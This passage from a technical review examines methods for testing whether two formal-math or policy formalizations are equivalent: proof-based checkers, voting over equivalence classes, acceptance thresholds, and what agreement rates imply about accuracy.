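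One of Liu and colleagues' pairs consists of two versions of the theorem that every finite group with an even number of elements contains an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. One version expresses evenness as `Even (card G)` and the other as a remainder of 0 on division by 2. The connecting proof converts one form of evenness into the other and applies the assumed theorem, without having to prove anything about groups.

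Poiroux and colleagues replaced the language model with a fixed sequence of strategies, so that BEq+ always gives the same verdict and runs on an ordinary processor. In each direction it tries three things:

1. Finish the proof with `exact?`, allowing it to use only the other statement.
2. Match the two conclusions, then derive the other statement's hypotheses from those of the goal.
3. Use the other statement to establish an intermediate fact, then derive the goal from that fact.

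Poiroux and colleagues tested BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, their collection of 3,752 human-labeled pairs of outputs and references. The first strategy alone had a precision of 100% and a recall of 30.9%. All three together had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%, so BEq+ missed about half of the correct outputs. It was still good for comparing systems, since its scores across 65 combinations of models and methods had a correlation of 0.974 with accuracy as measured by people. Low recall matters much more for deciding whether two particular outputs agree.

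A more basic weakness of BEq+ is that its last steps use powerful tactics, which can sometimes prove the goal from the library without relying on the other statement. In one ProofNetVerif pair, the reference states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside disjoint open sets. The output concludes only that the sets are disjoint, which is already one of its hypotheses in different notation. BEq+ accepts the pair. To derive the reference from the output, its script uses the output to show that the sets are disjoint, which the reference already assumes, and then a Mathlib theorem proves the whole result. The output appears in the script but not in Lean's finished proof.

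### SemantEq's four kinds of step

Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues start from the steps that may connect two statements. In SemantEq, two statements are equivalent if a chain of allowed steps leads from each one to the other. There are four kinds of step:

- Logical rearrangement reorders or regroups the parts of a statement without adding or removing a basic claim. "A and B" can become "B and A".
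- Bridge rewriting replaces one expression with another using an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library. In one competition problem, the reference divides a whole sum by 90 and the alternative version divides each term by 90. Two library equations turn one into the other, without proving the trigonometric identity that the problem is about.
- A change of variables adds an unused variable or replaces a general variable with a particular expression. Together with bridges, it can turn a claim about natural numbers into one about non-negative integers.
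- Structural weakening moves to a weaker statement, for example by dropping one part of an "and", adding an alternative with "or", or adding a hypothesis.

The test requires a chain of steps in both directions because a step can weaken a statement. A chain can lead from "A and B" to A, but the reverse chain would have to supply B, and no step is meant to prove anything new. Under provable equivalence, a prover could get from A to "A and B" by taking B from the library.

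Bridges are the weak point of the definition. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues assume that the library's equations and "if and only if" theorems change a statement's form without changing its content. They prove that without bridges a chain can't add even a claim such as 4 = 4. But some bridges have hypotheses that a library proof can satisfy. They acknowledge that such a bridge could connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent. The definition alone therefore doesn't exclude trivial equivalence, so the programs that apply it need extra restrictions.

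SemantEq-Eval, which searches for chains without a language model, has four such safeguards. Before searching, it checks whether it can prove some part of the goal that the other statement doesn't assert, and rejects the pair if it can. It inspects every library fact in the finished proof. It rejects proofs that reach the goal through a contradiction, which protects against false statements and contradictory hypotheses. Finally, it repeats the proof's steps without the other statement and rejects the proof if they still work.

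To test these safeguards, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs, half of them from ProofNetVerif and half constructed.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Accepted by BEq+ | Accepted by SemantEq-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ProofNetVerif | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| One side makes an extra claim | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Different theorems about the same objects | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrelated true statements | 14 | 13 | 0 |
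| Contradictory hypotheses | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 0 |

The 54 acceptances cannot be used to estimate how often BEq+ fails in practice, because the set deliberately includes every ProofNetVerif test pair that BEq+ wrongly accepted. With all four safeguards switched off, SemantEq-Eval accepted 35 of the pairs, so the limits on its search steps were not enough on their own.

On the 1,303 usable pairs in ProofNetVerif's test portion, the gap was much smaller. SemantEq-Eval accepted 242 of the 369 equivalent pairs and no non-equivalent pairs, giving 100% precision and 65.6% recall. BEq+ accepted 228 equivalent pairs and 10 non-equivalent pairs, giving 95.8% precision and 61.8% recall. These figures use Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues' revised labels. With the published labels, recall was 51.4% for SemantEq-Eval and 48.8% for BEq+.

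The revision probably makes the recall of 65.6% look better than it should. The researchers relabelled 102 pairs as "non-equivalent", and they had reviewed 88 of these because their own programs failed to accept them. They did not look for mistakes among the pairs already labelled non-equivalent. The comparison with BEq+ is more reliable because the ranking is the same under both sets of labels and BEq+ had accepted only two of the relabelled pairs. Although SemantEq-Eval's measured precision is perfect, the researchers know of one pair that it wrongly accepts in the validation portion, which they did not score.

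### Auditing the proofs of stronger provers

Almost nine times as much computing time helped SemantEq-Eval find at most three more equivalent pairs, because many of the equivalences it missed needed steps that its search can't take, such as constructing a new object. A language model can take those steps, but it can also find shortcuts that prove unrelated statements equivalent.

Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write proofs for 407 equivalent pairs and 104 non-equivalent ones. When the prompt required only that the proofs be correct, the model proved both directions for 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. The proofs were valid, so Lean correctly accepted them. One pair concerned the centre of a group, the elements that commute with all the others. The reference states that the centre of a product of two groups is isomorphic to the product of their centres, while the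 output states that the two are equal as sets. To derive the output, the model introduced the reference under a name it never used again and finished with a library theorem, so the proof still works without the line that mentions the reference.

A second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, reads the finished proof and checks what each part contributes. With the best of four prompts, it certified 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%), compared with 266 for the search without a model. It certified none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs in both directions, but most of those pairs had entered the label review partly because the audit had rejected them. The gain in recall is therefore better evidence that a stronger prover can be useful if a separate check determines which proofs count.

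Yu and colleagues tested the effect of strengthening the prover while keeping the acceptance rule the same. Of 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs labelled non-equivalent, BEq+ accepted 2 in its default form and 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna as an additional prover. They conclude that stronger search adds false acceptances without improving agreement with human judgement. Their figures are more favourable than this conclusion, because acceptance among 787 pairs that they considered equivalent rose from 60.7% to 68.9%, or about 65 more correct verdicts. False acceptance is a clearer problem in their set of 50 unrelated but provable pairs, where every version of BEq+ accepted at least 94%.

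### Structural and graded comparisons

Yu and colleagues' own method, Structure-Aware Equivalence, requires corresponding parts of two statements to play the same role. It first pairs the variables, matching them by type and by whether the statement makes its claim for all values or for some value. If both statements have premises, it compares premises with premises and conclusions with conclusions, using the same variable pairing throughout. If neither has premises, it compares the two sides of each equation or inequality separately. If only one has premises, the method treats the statements as not equivalent.

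That last rule excludes "4 = 4", because output 3 has premises and "4 = 4" has none. But it also excludes "2/3 × 6 = 4", which most readers would accept as a faithful formalization of the recurring decimal problem. The method also has the same gap as Li, Wu and colleagues' split when two conclusions are provable without their premises. Yu and colleagues mention a stricter version that would also compare the structure inside premises and conclusions, but it would reject more rewordings.

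Their program, ACE, has three verdicts: equivalent, inequivalent and inconclusive. It judged none of the 50 unrelated pairs equivalent. Of the 787 pairs that Yu and colleagues considered equivalent, it accepted 56.5% to 58.6%, depending on the prover, and declared about 32% inequivalent. In one pair it declared inequivalent, the reference uses the term "nilpotent" for an element x of a ring, while the output states the definition, that some power of x is zero. The definition introduces an extra variable for the power, which ACE can't pair with anything. A verdict of inequivalent therefore means that two statements differ in structure, but they may still mean the same thing.

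A tree-edit measure gives a degree of similarity instead of a yes-or-no answer. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one, GTED, that represents each statement as a tree of operations and adds up the weights of the edits that turn one tree into the other. Some edits, such as renaming a variable, count for less than others. The measure can give partial credit to an output that omits one hypothesis. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Outputs 1 and 3 differ in a single constant, so such a measure would presumably rate them as close, although one is false and the other is faithful. GTED also produces no checkable proof.

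### When both statements are model outputs

Liu, Poiroux, Yu and Li, Ammanamanchi and their colleagues measured error rates on pairs in which one formalization was a reference. Li, Wu and colleagues compared outputs with one another, but they reported how often the output they selected was correct, not how often the individual comparisons were wrong. The published error rates may not hold for pairs of outputs.

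One reason is that references are usually true theorems, even if they are not always faithful, whereas model outputs are often false. If one side of every validation pair is a reference, few pairs will have two false statements, as outputs 1 and 4 do. Assuming output 1 as a theorem leads to a contradiction, from which output 4 or any other statement can be derived. Contradictory hypotheses may also be more common in outputs than in references, and the 100 assembled pairs include only four examples of them.

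The precision and recall of BEq+ also depend on the pairs being compared. In the ProofNetVerif test, 28% of the pairs were equivalent under the revised labels, and BEq+ wrongly accepted about 1.1% of the others. If only 5% of pairs were equivalent and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 95.8% to about 75%. Recall could rise, because a model that formalizes the same source twice often writes nearly the same statement, as Feng and colleagues found with o3, and near-copies are easy to match. Outputs from different models may be harder to match.

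A proof in only one direction is also harder to interpret without a trusted reference. If an output follows from a trusted reference but not the other way round, the output is probably too weak. The same result between two outputs suggests that one is stronger, but the stronger one could be faithful or claim too much.

Failing to prove that two formalizations are equivalent doesn't show that they differ, even when one of them is a reference. SemantEq-Eval rejected 1,061 of the ProofNetVerif test pairs, and 127 of these (12%) were equivalent. Li, Wu and colleagues found two outputs that differed only in the spaces around a 4. The spaces changed how Isabelle inferred the number's type, and the prover failed to show that the outputs were equivalent. In another case, one output squared a number with `^` and the other with `powr`, Isabelle's operation for real exponents. Isabelle defines the two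 operations differently, though a reader would take the outputs to mean the same thing.

Showing that two formalizations differ requires positive evidence, such as a case that satisfies one and not the other. For example, an 18-year-old patient satisfies age ≥ 18 but not age > 18. Two true theorems both hold in every case, so a program has to look for a counterexample in their premises or conclusions. If it finds neither a proof of equivalence nor a counterexample, "unresolved" is a more accurate verdict than "different".

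### How the choice of threshold affects the verdict

A better prover can't settle every disagreement about whether two formalizations mean the same thing, because some disagreements are about what should count as the same. Yu and colleagues give the example of formalizing "f is a constant function". One version requires all values of f to be equal, and another requires some value c that f always takes. The two agree in ordinary cases, but if f maps the empty set to itself, the first is true because there are no values to compare, and the second is false because no c exists. Whether this matters depends on whether the source meant to include such a function.

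Reviewers of ProofNetVerif used different criteria to label outputs. Poiroux and colleagues asked whether an output was faithful to the natural-language source. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked whether it made the same claim as the reference. Yu and colleagues asked whether one natural-language statement could faithfully describe both the output and the reference, and disputed 340 of the 1,127 "equivalent" labels in the whole collection. Some of the resulting label changes do not correct mistakes. For example, one exercise comes from a textbook in which any two elements of an ordered set are comparable. Four outputs included that assumption, but the reference did not. The outputs were closer to the book, but they were relabelled "non-equivalent" because they made a narrower claim than the reference.

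Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues also changed their minds about one of their own pairs, which formalizes a 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about functions on the positive real numbers. The reference uses a type that contains only positive numbers, while the output uses all real numbers and lists positivity among the conditions that characterize the solutions. A handwritten Lean proof shows that the two statements are logically equivalent, and a strong language model agreed. The researchers eventually ruled the statements not equivalent, because the output asserts that every solution is positive, while the reference builds this into the type. When they moved positivity into the output's hypotheses, their audit accepted the pair.

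Someone looking for unfaithful outputs could reasonably ignore that difference, since both versions describe the same solutions, but it might matter to someone who wants to substitute one statement for the other in a larger Lean project. A stricter threshold misses fewer real differences but gives human reviewers more harmless ones to check. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

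## Combining pairwise verdicts into groups and scores

An equivalence checker compares two outputs at a time, but a model may write ten or fifty for the same source. To combine the verdicts, researchers usually sort the outputs into equivalence classes and count the members of each class. This amounts to a majority vote over meanings, since outputs that differ only in variable names or notation are counted together.

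### From pairs to equivalence classes

For k outputs from one source, a program typically takes these steps:

1. It discards the outputs that don't type-check.
2. It runs the equivalence checker on pairs of the remaining outputs. If all k remain, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs.
3. It puts two outputs in the same class if the checker proved them equivalent, either directly or through a chain of other outputs.
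4. It scores each output by the size of its class, often as a share of all the outputs.
5. It returns an output from the largest class, or abstains if that class is too small.

Ten outputs form 45 pairs, 50 form 1,225 and 1,000 form 499,500, so checking every pair soon takes a lot of computation. Li, Wu and colleagues skip many of the checks by using transitivity, which means that if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C. Ten outputs need only nine checks if they are all equivalent, but all 45 if no two are.

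The four outputs for the recurring decimal problem all type-check. Of their six pairs, a checker that compares premises and conclusions separately should prove only outputs 2 and 3 equivalent, so these two score 2/4 each, while outputs 1 and 4 score 1/4 each. The program returns output 2 or 3, and both are faithful. A vote on exact text would have ended in a four-way tie. A rule requiring more than half of the votes would have rejected all four outputs, because outputs 2 and 3 make up only half. If GPT-4 had also written 0.66 in output 4, two classes of two would have tied.

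Mistakes by the checker can change the classes. Suppose a model writes five outputs, A to E. The checker proves A = B, B = C and D = E, times out on A = C, and finds no proof for the six pairs that connect A, B or C with D or E. A = C still follows by transitivity, so the outputs form a class of three (A, B, C) with a score of 60% and a class of two (D, E) with a score of 40%. If the program instead required a direct proof for every pair within a class, A and C could not be together, so no class would have more than two members and the vote would be a tie.

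If the checker also wrongly accepts C = D, a chain of accepted pairs runs from A to E, so all five outputs fall into one class with a score of 100%, and the program may return any of them. The score doesn't reflect that the checker found no proof for the other five pairs between the two groups. A missing proof often does no harm, because another chain may connect the same outputs, but one false proof can merge two classes of any size.

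A false merger becomes more likely as the number of outputs grows. Two classes of five have 25 pairs between them, and two classes of 25 have 625. Poiroux and colleagues' figures for all of ProofNetVerif, with its original labels, imply that BEq+ wrongly accepted about 11 of the 2,610 non-equivalent pairs, or 0.4%. If it made these errors independently at that rate, the chance of at least one false merger would be about 2.5% for the five outputs above, 10% for two classes of five and 93% for two classes of 25. The true figures are probably lower, because outputs with nearly the same text tend to get the same verdict. Still, a checker precise enough for single pairs can be too unreliable for large groups. A program could guard against this by requiring several proofs before merging two groups, or by looking for a counterexample between distant members such as A and E.

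Grouping by transitivity can also loosen the standard of sameness. Although logical equivalence is transitive, a checker like BEq accepts only brief proofs, so it may match A with B and B with C but reject A with C. Grouping would still put A and C in the same class.

### Choosing one output

Li, Wu and colleagues used class sizes to choose the best of ten outputs. They tested five models on 400 competition problems from the MATH dataset and on miniF2F. For comparison, they also chose the output that the model had given the highest probability. These probabilities weren't available for GPT-4 and Codex, so the researchers asked those two models to rank their own outputs.

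Choosing from the largest class raised GPT-4's accuracy from 37.5% to 42.0% on MATH and from 32.9% to 41.1% on miniF2F. All five models improved on both sets, by between 1.6 and 10.7 percentage points. Selecting outputs by whether an automatic prover could prove them worked much worse, because the provers couldn't prove many faithful statements. GPT-4's accuracy on MATH with this method was 24.5%.

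The MATH results are more reliable than the miniF2F results because people checked the MATH outputs by hand. On miniF2F, the researchers used automatic provers to compare the chosen output with the reference. An output in a form that provers handle easily can get more votes and is also more likely to pass that comparison, so the method may look better on miniF2F than it is.

Voting works only if the faithful formalization appears more often than any particular wrong one. On the 111 hardest MATH problems, GPT-4's accuracy was 24.3% with or without voting, but at the next difficulty level down, voting raised it from 26.3% to 34.0%. The classes of equivalent formalizations also seem to have been small. The checker proved an average of 2.33 equivalences per problem, and a much weaker version proved 2.13 and gave nearly the same accuracy. If those counts include every matching pair, the largest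 class had fewer than three members out of ten on average, because a class of three already contains three matching pairs.

Every output in a class gets the same score from class size. Li, Wu and colleagues' checker treats "4 = 4" as equivalent to the faithful outputs 2 and 3, for example, so class size can't separate them. Combining class size with a score for how closely each output's back-translation resembles the source raised GPT-4's accuracy by another 3.3 points on MATH and 2.5 on miniF2F.

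The classes can also save time when a person makes the final choice. After showing one output, the program removes that output's whole class and takes the next output from what remains, so the reviewer doesn't read the same interpretation twice. Li, Wu and colleagues estimate that this reduced the number of GPT-4 outputs a person would need to label by 16.3% on MATH and 18.3% on miniF2F. The advantage shrinks if the reviewer is willing to look at several outputs. With three choices per MATH problem, at least one was correct for 54.5% of problems, compared with 53.5% when GPT-4 ranked its own outputs.

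### How much of the gain comes from voting

Discarding malformed outputs improves accuracy even without a vote, and Poiroux and colleagues measured the effects of filtering and voting separately. After filtering their 50 outputs per exercise, they compared several ways of choosing one from the rest. These included picking at random, voting for the most common text after standardizing details such as spacing and theorem names, and using Self-BLEU to find the output whose text overlapped most with the others. People then judged the chosen outputs for the test half of ProofNet#.

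| Model | Single output, no filter | Filter, random pick | Filter, most common text | Filter, Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 42.9% | 44.6% | 45.1% |
| Llemma 34B | 12.5% | 19.6% | 27.7% | 28.3% |
| Llemma 7B | 10.9% | 21.2% | 23.9% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.3% | 13.6% | 14.7% | 12.0% |

GPT-4o gained 14.1 points, 11.9 from the filter and 2.2 from the choice among the remaining outputs. On a test set of 186 exercises, 2.2 points is about four exercises, and a different random pick could easily have changed the result by that much. The choice mattered more for Llemma 34B, adding 8.7 points on top of the 7.1 from the filter.

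Voting without the filter was much less effective. On the other half of ProofNet#, choosing GPT-4o's most common output text raised accuracy from 26.2% for a single output to 29.5%, while filtering and then picking at random reached 43.2%. Without the filter, the most common text may not be well formed.

Neither of these methods uses an equivalence checker. Poiroux and colleagues also tried the method of Li, Wu and colleagues, using BEq+ to form the classes, and found that it did no better than comparing text and took far more computation. They tested only two small models, Llama 3 8B and Llemma 7B, and BEq+ misses about half of all equivalences, so it can put equivalent outputs in separate classes. The result is therefore weak evidence against equivalence classes in general, but it shows that text comparison can work at least as well when all the outputs come from one model and often share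 the same wording. Outputs from different models are less likely to match word for word.

Li, Wu and colleagues compared class voting with the models' own rankings, with provability and with a grouping based on text similarity, but not with a type-check filter alone. A malformed output can't be proved equivalent to anything, so choosing from the largest class usually removes malformed outputs. Some of the improvement they attribute to logical equivalence may come from this filtering.

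Both studies also used old models. The newest in the table, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024. A filter has less to remove when a model's outputs nearly always type-check, so these results are weak evidence of how much current models would gain from either step.

### When the largest class is wrong

Some newer systems vote on the answer that each formalization produces. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) describes one for logic questions with a fixed set of answers. A model writes several plans and formalizations, and a solver works out which answers each formalization allows. The system discards every formalization that doesn't lead to exactly one answer, and returns the most common answer among the rest. This avoids using an equivalence checker, but formalizations with different meanings can count toward the same answer. For example, two formalizations of a refund policy might contain errors in different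 clauses and both imply that a customer qualifies. That is acceptable if the user needs only the answer, but not if the user wants to keep the formalization and apply it to other customers.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also groups solutions by their final answers, so that 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 count as the same answer, and notes that solutions with the same answer may have different formalizations. Its classes can be weighted by something other than their size, such as scores from a model that ranks the candidates.

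Acar and Goldweber tested voting on the formalizations themselves, using the 20 cloud-configuration rules whose outputs had disagreed. For each rule, an expert compared the winning class with how AWS treated configurations that followed or broke the rule. The winning class matched the expert's formalization for 8 rules. For 7 it was too strict and would block some permitted configurations, and for 5 it was too weak and would let violations through.

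One of the five weak results concerned a rule that all methods in a stage of Amazon's API Gateway must have logging enabled. A stage is a deployed version of a programming interface, and its methods are the requests it accepts. Ten outputs formed classes of four, three, two and one. The class of four required logging for any methods that exist, so a stage with no methods would pass. The class of three also required at least one method to exist, which was the intended reading, but it lost by four votes to three.

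Acar and Goldweber's alternative orders the classes by strength, using a solver to work out which classes imply which others. The program starts from the strongest classes and, at each step towards a weaker one, asks a language model whether the additional cases that the weaker class allows still comply with the source. In the API Gateway example, the only additional cases are stages with no methods. The model didn't accept that such a stage complies, so the program kept the stricter formalization. Unlike a vote, this procedure uses the source again and doesn't depend on how many outputs are in each class.

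The chosen formalization matched the expert's in 18 of the 20 cases and was too strict in the other two. When the researchers asked the same model to judge each formalization as a whole, its choice matched in only 6 cases, was too strict in 3 and too weak in 5, and the model rejected every candidate in the remaining 6. The smaller questions seem to have been easier for the model to answer.

The procedure can fail because it assumes the strongest classes are strong enough. In a larger study of 152 rules, Acar and Goldweber used the same model to look for bad selections and inspected the ones it flagged. Of the 13 they confirmed, 3 resulted from wrong answers by the model, and in the other 10 no output was strong enough. They count the 10 as abstentions, which gives a success rate of at least 98.0%. But they identified those cases only by reviewing them by hand, and counting them as failures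 would lower the rate to 91.4%. Both rates could be too high because nobody inspected the selections the model didn't flag.

### Setting a threshold for acceptance

A program that always picks the largest class will return a formalization even if ten outputs have ten different meanings. Where a wrong formalization would do serious harm, the program can abstain unless the largest class has a minimum share of the votes. With a threshold of two-thirds, it would abstain on outputs A to E before the false merger, because the largest class has only 60%, and return an answer after it.

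The share also depends on whether the program counts outputs that fail to type-check. If seven of ten outputs fail and the other three agree, their class has 100% of the outputs that type-check but only 30% of all outputs. Counting the failures treats them as a sign that the source is hard to formalize, while excluding them treats them as irrelevant to the source's meaning. A threshold is ambiguous unless the researchers specify which share they use.

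AWS's Automated Reasoning checks service uses a threshold. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the service's method, which checks statements against a company's written policies by translating each statement several times and comparing the translations. In a later, more detailed version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues, a model first turns the policy document into a set of logical rules. When a chatbot answers a customer's question, three models separately translate the exchange into claims, and a solver tests each claim against the rules.

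Each claim has a premise and a conclusion. In "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion is that the visitor may enter. The claim's confidence score is the share of the three translations that imply it without contradicting its premise. The score is not the size of an equivalence class, because it tests implication in only one direction. Suppose two models translate the sentence correctly and the third leaves out the premise, which produces the stronger claim that anyone may enter. The stronger claim implies the correct one, so the correct claim scores 3/3. The stronger claim scores 1/3, because the two correct translations don't imply it. A weaker claim can therefore gain support from translations with a different meaning.

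By default, the service requires a score of 3/3. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, users can set a different threshold for each test, and the service marks anything below the threshold as ambiguous instead of giving a verdict.

An and colleagues measured the effect on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. They ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. Approving the answer was correct in 1,131 of them.

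| Requirement | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no comparison | 317 | 27 | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| At least two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 16.9% | 93.2% |
| All three agree | 169 | 10 | 14.9% | 94.4% |

Requiring all three translations to agree eliminated 63% of the wrong approvals but also 47% of the correct ones, so the comparison separates good translations from bad ones, but not sharply. The paper's main claim is that the system exceeds 99% "soundness", the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. Soundness rose from 98.4% to 99.4%. However, the measure rewards abstention, as An and colleagues acknowledge, and a system that never approved anything would score 100%. Among approved answers, the error rate fell from 7.8% to 5.6%.

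Comparing translations also can't correct a mistake in the policy rules, because all three translations use the same rules. A model wrote the rules for this test, and nobody reviewed them. In a small separate test with 62 statements about an airline's refund policy, several hours of human review of the rules raised correct approvals from 11 to 20, out of a possible 44, and reduced wrong approvals from two to none.

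The value of such a strict threshold depends on what happens to the rejected answers. An and colleagues suggest passing them to a person or having a model revise them. In a test with policies from six businesses, a model revised the rejected answers using the service's feedback, and the share that the service approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. These are the service's own verdicts, and each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, so the increase doesn't show how many of the newly approved answers were correct.

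### Ranking systems by agreement with a panel

Besides choosing an output or setting a threshold for a single source, an evaluator can use agreement to compare systems across many sources. The evaluator has a panel of models formalize each source, takes the largest class of equivalent outputs as the panel's answer, and scores each system by how often its output is equivalent to that answer. A Bradley–Terry ranking instead estimates each system's strength from judgements about which of two outputs is better.

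The panel's answer replaces the reference, so errors in it distort the scores just as errors in a reference would. Suppose the panel is right on 80 of 100 sources and the equivalence checker makes no mistakes.

- System X is faithful on all 100 sources. It agrees with the panel on 80, so it scores 80%.
- System Y is faithful on the same 80 sources as the panel and repeats the panel's error on the other 20. Its accuracy is 80%, but it scores 100%.
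- System Z is faithful on 72 of the 80 sources that the panel gets right. On the other 20, it is faithful on 3, repeats the panel's error on 12 and makes a different error on 5. Its accuracy is 75%, but it scores 84%.

The ranking is Y, Z, X, although X is the only system without errors. Let a be the share of sources on which both the system and the panel are right, b the share on which only the system is right, and e the share on which both make the same error. The system's accuracy is a + b and its agreement with the panel is a + e, so the agreement score exceeds accuracy by e − b. If this difference is about the same for every system, the ranking is still correct. But b is large only when a system is often right where the panel is wrong, so the method most underrates systems that are better than the panel. It is better suited to finding systems that are clearly worse.

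A system built on the same model as two of the three panel members will probably share more of their errors, which increases e. If the system is a panel member, it helps decide the answer it has to match, so the evaluator should remove its vote before scoring it. A similar circularity affects one comparison in Acar and Goldweber's larger study. They measured how often rival methods chose a formalization weaker than those their own procedure had approved, which happened on 23.7% of the rules for voting. Their own procedure passes this test by construction, as they point out, so the result can't show which method is more accurate.

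The rules for missing verdicts can change the ranking too. Suppose two systems each formalize 100 sources, with these results:

| Result | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Output doesn't type-check | 40 | 5 |
| Proved equivalent to the panel's answer | 51 | 70 |
| Counterexample shows a difference | 6 | 5 |
| Checker times out | 3 | 20 |
| **Agreement as a share of all sources** | **51.0%** | **70.0%** |
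| **Agreement as a share of outputs that type-check** | **85.0%** | **73.7%** |
| **Agreement as a share of comparisons with a verdict** | **89.5%** | **93.3%** |

Q leads if every failure counts against a system. P leads if the evaluator ignores malformed outputs but treats timeouts as disagreements, and Q leads if it ignores both. Ignoring malformed outputs favours a system that produces well-formed statements only for easy sources. Counting timeouts as disagreements penalizes a system for writing faithful statements in a form that the checker can't match to the panel's.

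Poiroux and colleagues' results for GPT-4o show the first of these effects in real data. With a single output per exercise, 42.9% of the outputs type-checked and 31.0% were correct, so 72% of the well-formed outputs were correct. When the method generated 50 outputs per exercise, filtered them and selected one with Self-BLEU, it found a well-formed output for 70.1% of exercises and a correct one for 45.1%, so 64% of the well-formed outputs were correct. The method is a large improvement over all exercises but appears worse when only well-formed outputs are counted, probably because the extra exercises it formalized were harder. If an evaluator publishes separate counts for malformed outputs, equivalences, counterexamples and timeouts, readers can see whether a ranking depends on which outputs are included.

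## What agreement and disagreement reveal about accuracy

An agreement rate, even if carefully counted, measures how often outputs match, not how often they are faithful. Inferring accuracy from it requires assumptions about the sources, the checker and the systems' errors. The reasoning is simpler if we assume that each source has a single meaning, so all faithful outputs are equivalent, and that the equivalence checker never makes a mistake. Neither assumption is realistic, but dropping them changes the results in predictable ways.

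### Disagreement sets a minimum error rate

When two outputs disagree, at most one of them is faithful. Suppose two systems each formalize 100 sources and disagree on 40. At least one output is wrong for each of those 40 sources, so the systems' error rates add up to at least 40% and average at least 20%, half the disagreement rate. In Maji's same-model test, the readings disagreed on about 41% of documents. If every document had one correct reading and every failed proof reflected a real difference, the average error rate would be at least 20%.

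The bound applies only to the average. A could be right on all 100 sources and B wrong on 40, or the other way round.

The true error rate can also be much higher than the bound, as an exact version of the calculation shows:

error rate of A + error rate of B = disagreement rate + share of sources on which both are wrong + share on which both make the same error

The last two terms can't be negative, so the two error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate. If A and B are both wrong on 30 of the 100 sources and make the same error on 10 of those, their error rates add up to 80% instead of the minimum of 40%.

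With more than two outputs, the largest equivalence class gives a better lower bound on errors than pairwise disagreement does. At most one class can be faithful, so the number of wrong outputs must be at least the number outside the largest class. The four outputs for the recurring decimal form classes of two, one and one, so at least two must be wrong, and exactly two are. Averaging over the six pairs, five of which disagree, would give a minimum error rate of only 42%, rather than 50%.

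A slightly tighter bound applies to separate reruns of one model. If the model formalizes a given source faithfully with probability q, two reruns are both faithful with probability q², so they agree at least that often. Over many sources, the average of q² is at least the square of the average q, so the model's accuracy can't exceed the square root of its agreement rate. If reruns agree on 64% of sources, accuracy is at most 80%, compared with 82% from the general bound.

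Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, derived a similar bound for yes-or-no classifiers. They trained two classifiers on separate halves of the training data and counted how often the two disagreed on unlabelled examples. They note that a classifier that always gives the same answer never disagrees with itself, however often it is wrong. In their experiments with randomly chosen training data, the estimate based on disagreement was too low, as expected.

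The rate at which two models disagree is sometimes close to their error rate. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, trained the same neural network twice with different random seeds. The two networks could have disagreed on anything from none of the test examples to twice the error rate, but their disagreement rate was very close to the error rate. This is an empirical finding about classifiers, and it would need to be confirmed separately for formalizations before anyone used it to estimate their accuracy.

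### Agreement has no matching guarantee

Two outputs agree if both are faithful or if both contain the same error. An agreement rate of 90% between two systems limits their average accuracy to 95%, but it doesn't set a minimum, because both systems could be wrong on every source where they agree.

Two systems' error rates limit how often both can make the same mistake, but don't determine it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, they will both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the more accurate model errs only where the other does, this rises to 5%.

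Shared errors also make a panel look more reliable than it is. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses judges that give numerical scores. If the judges' errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the expected disagreement is proportional to 1 − ρ. As ρ approaches 1, the disagreement disappears, but the errors remain and averaging the scores no longer reduces them.

A simple model shows how much confidence an agreement deserves. Let each of two outputs be correct with probability p, independently of the other, and let two wrong outputs coincide with probability c. Both outputs are correct with probability p². Both are wrong in the same way with probability (1 − p)²c. An agreement comes from one of these two cases, so

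P(correct given agreement) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²c)

| Accuracy of each output (p) | c = 0.05 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | over 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 82% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 47% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 11% | 6% |

For yes-or-no questions, c is always 1 because there is only one wrong answer. Formalizations can be wrong in many ways, as outputs 1 and 4 of the recurring decimal example were, so agreement between them can be much stronger evidence of correctness. But if one mistake is much more common than the others, c will be high even though many other mistakes are possible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, and found rates well above chance.

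Agreement can even be evidence against an output. It makes an output more likely to be correct only if c is less than p/(1 − p). This is always true for p = 0.6, but for p = 0.2 it requires c to be below 0.25. If p is 0.2 and c is 0.5, an output that agrees with another has only an 11% chance of being correct, down from 20% before the comparison.

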